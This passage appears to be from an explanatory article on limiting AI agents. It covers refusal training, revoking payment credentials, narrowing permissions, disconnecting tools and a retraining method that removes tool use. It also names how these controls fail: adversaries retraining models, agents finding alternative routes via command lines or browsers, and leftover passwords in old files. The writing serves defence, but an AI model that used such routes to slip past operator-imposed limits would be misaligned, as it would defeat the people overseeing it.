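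This worked fairly well, and the smaller model's score on public figures stayed low (46.7) when the team replaced several search tools. But the model still used tools on 63.6% of the forbidden questions, down from 76.6%. Chen and colleagues assume an adversary who controls the prompts and tools but doesn't retrain the model. They ran all their experiments on four consumer graphics cards, so an adversary might also be able to afford to train the model in the opposite direction.

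A model's refusal gives limited protection for facts, because anyone who can run the search can read the results without the model's help. Refusal matters more when the user wants an agent to carry out a procedure that they couldn't manage themselves.

### Withdrawing access

The company can also leave the know-how in place and take away what the agent needs to use it. If the company revokes the agent's payment credentials, the agent can't pay refunds through that account, whether its know-how is in a skill file, its memory or its weights. The company can instead narrow the permission, for example by allowing only payments of up to 200 euros to the account that paid the invoice.

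Zhou and colleagues treat the rules for calling tools and granting permissions as a layer separate from skills. An operator can therefore change an agent's access without editing its instructions, and test the new limit by trying a forbidden action.

An operator who disconnects tools stops all use of them through that harness, without training. But the model keeps its ability to use them and can do so again as soon as someone reconnects them. Xu and colleagues describe ToolDelete, a method that retrains a model to remove its ability to use chosen tools. When they used it on 20% of the tools that a model with 7 billion parameters had learned to use, the model's score with those tools fell from 75.7 to 28.7, and its score with the others barely changed.

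Access limits work best for abilities that depend on one tool. An agent with a command line or a web browser can often find another way to do the same thing, and removing those tools would prevent much of its useful work. An agent without payment access can still explain to a person how to issue a refund, which may be all that someone with a harmful purpose needs. The limits also depend on the operator finding every credential the agent could use, including passwords in old files.

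Revoking access doesn't reverse earlier actions. The company can correct its records after a wrong payment, but it can't take back information the agent has sent to a stranger. The developer of an open-weight model can't revoke its access, because the people who download the model supply their own tools and credentials.
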